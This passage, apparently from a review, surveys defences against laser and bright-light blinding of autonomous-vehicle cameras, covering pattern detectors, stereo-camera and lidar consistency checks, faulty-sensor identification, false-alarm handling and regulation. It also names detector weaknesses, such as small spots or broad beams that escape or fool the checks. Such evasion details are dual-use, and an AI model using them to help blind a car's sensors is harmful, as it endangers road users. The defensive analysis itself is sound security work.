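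Newer detectors also look for laser patterns that cover only part of an image. In *Blinded by the Beam*, Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied a "static" laser attack, which uses a fixed pattern, such as bright streaks or green circles, instead of adjusting the laser continuously. These patterns made object recognition less accurate and disrupted the combination of camera and lidar data.

Simple image filters and colour checks found the obvious patterns, but finding subtler ones required analysing their geometry. Solanki and colleagues combined both approaches in a detector that ran in real time on a compact computer and was more than 90% accurate. A fixed pattern is probably easier to recognise than light that changes or comes from an unfamiliar source, because it looks much the same each time. The accuracy figure combines missed attacks and false alarms, which have very different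 consequences on the road.

*Laser Guard* takes a similar approach. It estimates which areas of an image a laser has altered, then uses statistics to decide whether they are abnormal. It detected about 70 to 75% of altered street-sign images and 80% of altered images of other objects. The check took about 24 milliseconds for laser spots and 57 for laser beams. The longer time is almost two frames at 30 frames per second, which is short compared with a driver's reaction time. The roughly 25 to 30% of altered sign images that it missed are a bigger concern.

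### Comparing cameras with each other and with lidar

A car can also detect a blinded camera by comparing its output with that of the car's other sensors. Petit and colleagues recommended several cameras with overlapping views because the narrow laser beam in their tests could reach only one camera at a time, though a wider beam could reach several. Extra cameras take up space, need careful alignment, and must take their pictures at the same moment with the same exposure. If the software makes all cameras share one exposure setting, a light shining into one of them can darken the images from the others.

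Zhang and colleagues developed a comparison method in 2021 that uses two cameras and a lidar. A nearby object appears in slightly different positions in the two camera images, and the size of this shift, called disparity, gives its distance:

distance = focal length × spacing between the cameras ÷ disparity

For each pixel, the software calculates one disparity from the camera images and another from the lidar's distance measurements. A pixel counts as inconsistent if the two values differ by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the smaller one. If the share of inconsistent pixels is too high, the software reports an attack.

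For example, if two cameras with a focal length of 700 pixels are half a metre apart, an object 20 metres away has a disparity of 17.5 pixels. If glare causes them to measure 10 pixels, which would put the object at 35 metres, the method marks the pixel as inconsistent. At 100 metres, the correct disparity is only 3.5 pixels. Even if the cameras placed the object at 200 metres, the disparity would be off by less than 2 pixels, and the method would not detect the error.

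The researchers tested the method on 1,000 sets of recorded driving data, with false objects added to the lidar data and bright spots to the camera images. They set the alarm threshold by choosing what share of normal samples could exceed it. With this share at 0%, the method detected 99.46% of attacks on average, and at 5% it detected 99.91%. A version with three cameras and no lidar detected at least 99.94%. A simpler method that compared the objects each sensor had found detected at most 67%, partly because many of the spots did not cover an object.

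However, the bright spots were large. In normal data, up to about 20% of the pixels were inconsistent, so a small spot that covered a stop sign and affected 1% of the pixels would hardly change the total. The false-alarm rates also come from ordinary driving images, and low sun, rain or a dirty lens could make more pixels inconsistent without any attack.

Zhang and colleagues then extended the method to identify which sensor is faulty. With one lidar and three cameras, the software uses one camera as a reference and runs three comparisons, each between the reference and two of the other sensors. A comparison fails if any of its sensors is faulty. If the lidar is faulty, both comparisons that include it fail and the third passes. If all three fail, the software identifies the reference camera as faulty, since it is the only sensor they have in common. In tests with one faulty sensor, the method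 identified it correctly 98.15% of the time at the best threshold.

With this set of sensors, the method can handle only one fault. If a broad beam blinds the two cameras that are not the reference, all three comparisons fail, and the software wrongly identifies the only working camera as faulty. With n cameras and a lidar, the method can identify up to n − 2 faulty sensors, so adding cameras helps as long as the same light cannot reach them all.

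After identifying a bad camera, the car still needs another sensor that covers the same area and software that can drive with the remaining data. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests how well combined camera and radar systems cope with eight camera attacks. These attacks involve different kinds of blur and an extra lens, but none blinds the camera with light.

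### From an alarm to a safe response

A car can still crash after detecting that its camera is blinded, because the alarm does not show where a hidden pedestrian is. In the QCar software-tampering test, the vehicle detected the change within 0.03 seconds and restored a trusted copy of the software 0.002 seconds later, which is fast enough for almost any driving situation. Restoring the software does not help when the camera is blinded, however, because the clean copy receives the same white image. The researchers did not test a fallback for a blinded camera.

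False alarms limit how strongly a car can respond. A detector that checks 30 frames per second with a false-alarm rate of 4% would raise about 4,300 false alarms per hour of normal driving. Real blinding is rare, so nearly every alarm would be false. A car that braked each time would be impossible to drive, and a driver who saw that many warnings would soon ignore them.

The software can wait for several alarms in a row before it responds. At 100 km/h, the car would travel less than 5 metres while waiting for five. The same low sun can cause false alarms in hundreds of consecutive frames, so waiting helps much less than it would if false alarms were independent of each other, when five in a row would occur only about once in 90 hours.

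The car can also match its response to the evidence. After a brief alarm, it could increase its following distance and give more weight to radar. If the alarm continues, it could slow down and warn the driver, and stop only if no other sensor covers the road ahead. This makes a false alarm less harmful.

An attacker can also exploit any automatic response to blinding. Petit and colleagues consider attackers who want to force a car to stop at the roadside or disrupt traffic. If a car stops whenever it detects blinding, such an attacker needs only enough light to trigger the detection, which may be much less than it takes to hide an object.

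Regulations leave much of this design to manufacturers. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires these systems to detect conditions that reduce their detection range and to respond, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to assess the risk of attacks and reduce the risks they identify, but it mainly covers how they manage security rather than particular camera defences.

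The driver is usually the final safeguard in driver-assistance systems. Tesla's owner's manuals, for example, warn that bright light can interfere with the cameras and tell drivers to be ready to take over at any time. However, a general warning does not alert a driver when the system has just stopped detecting the car ahead.
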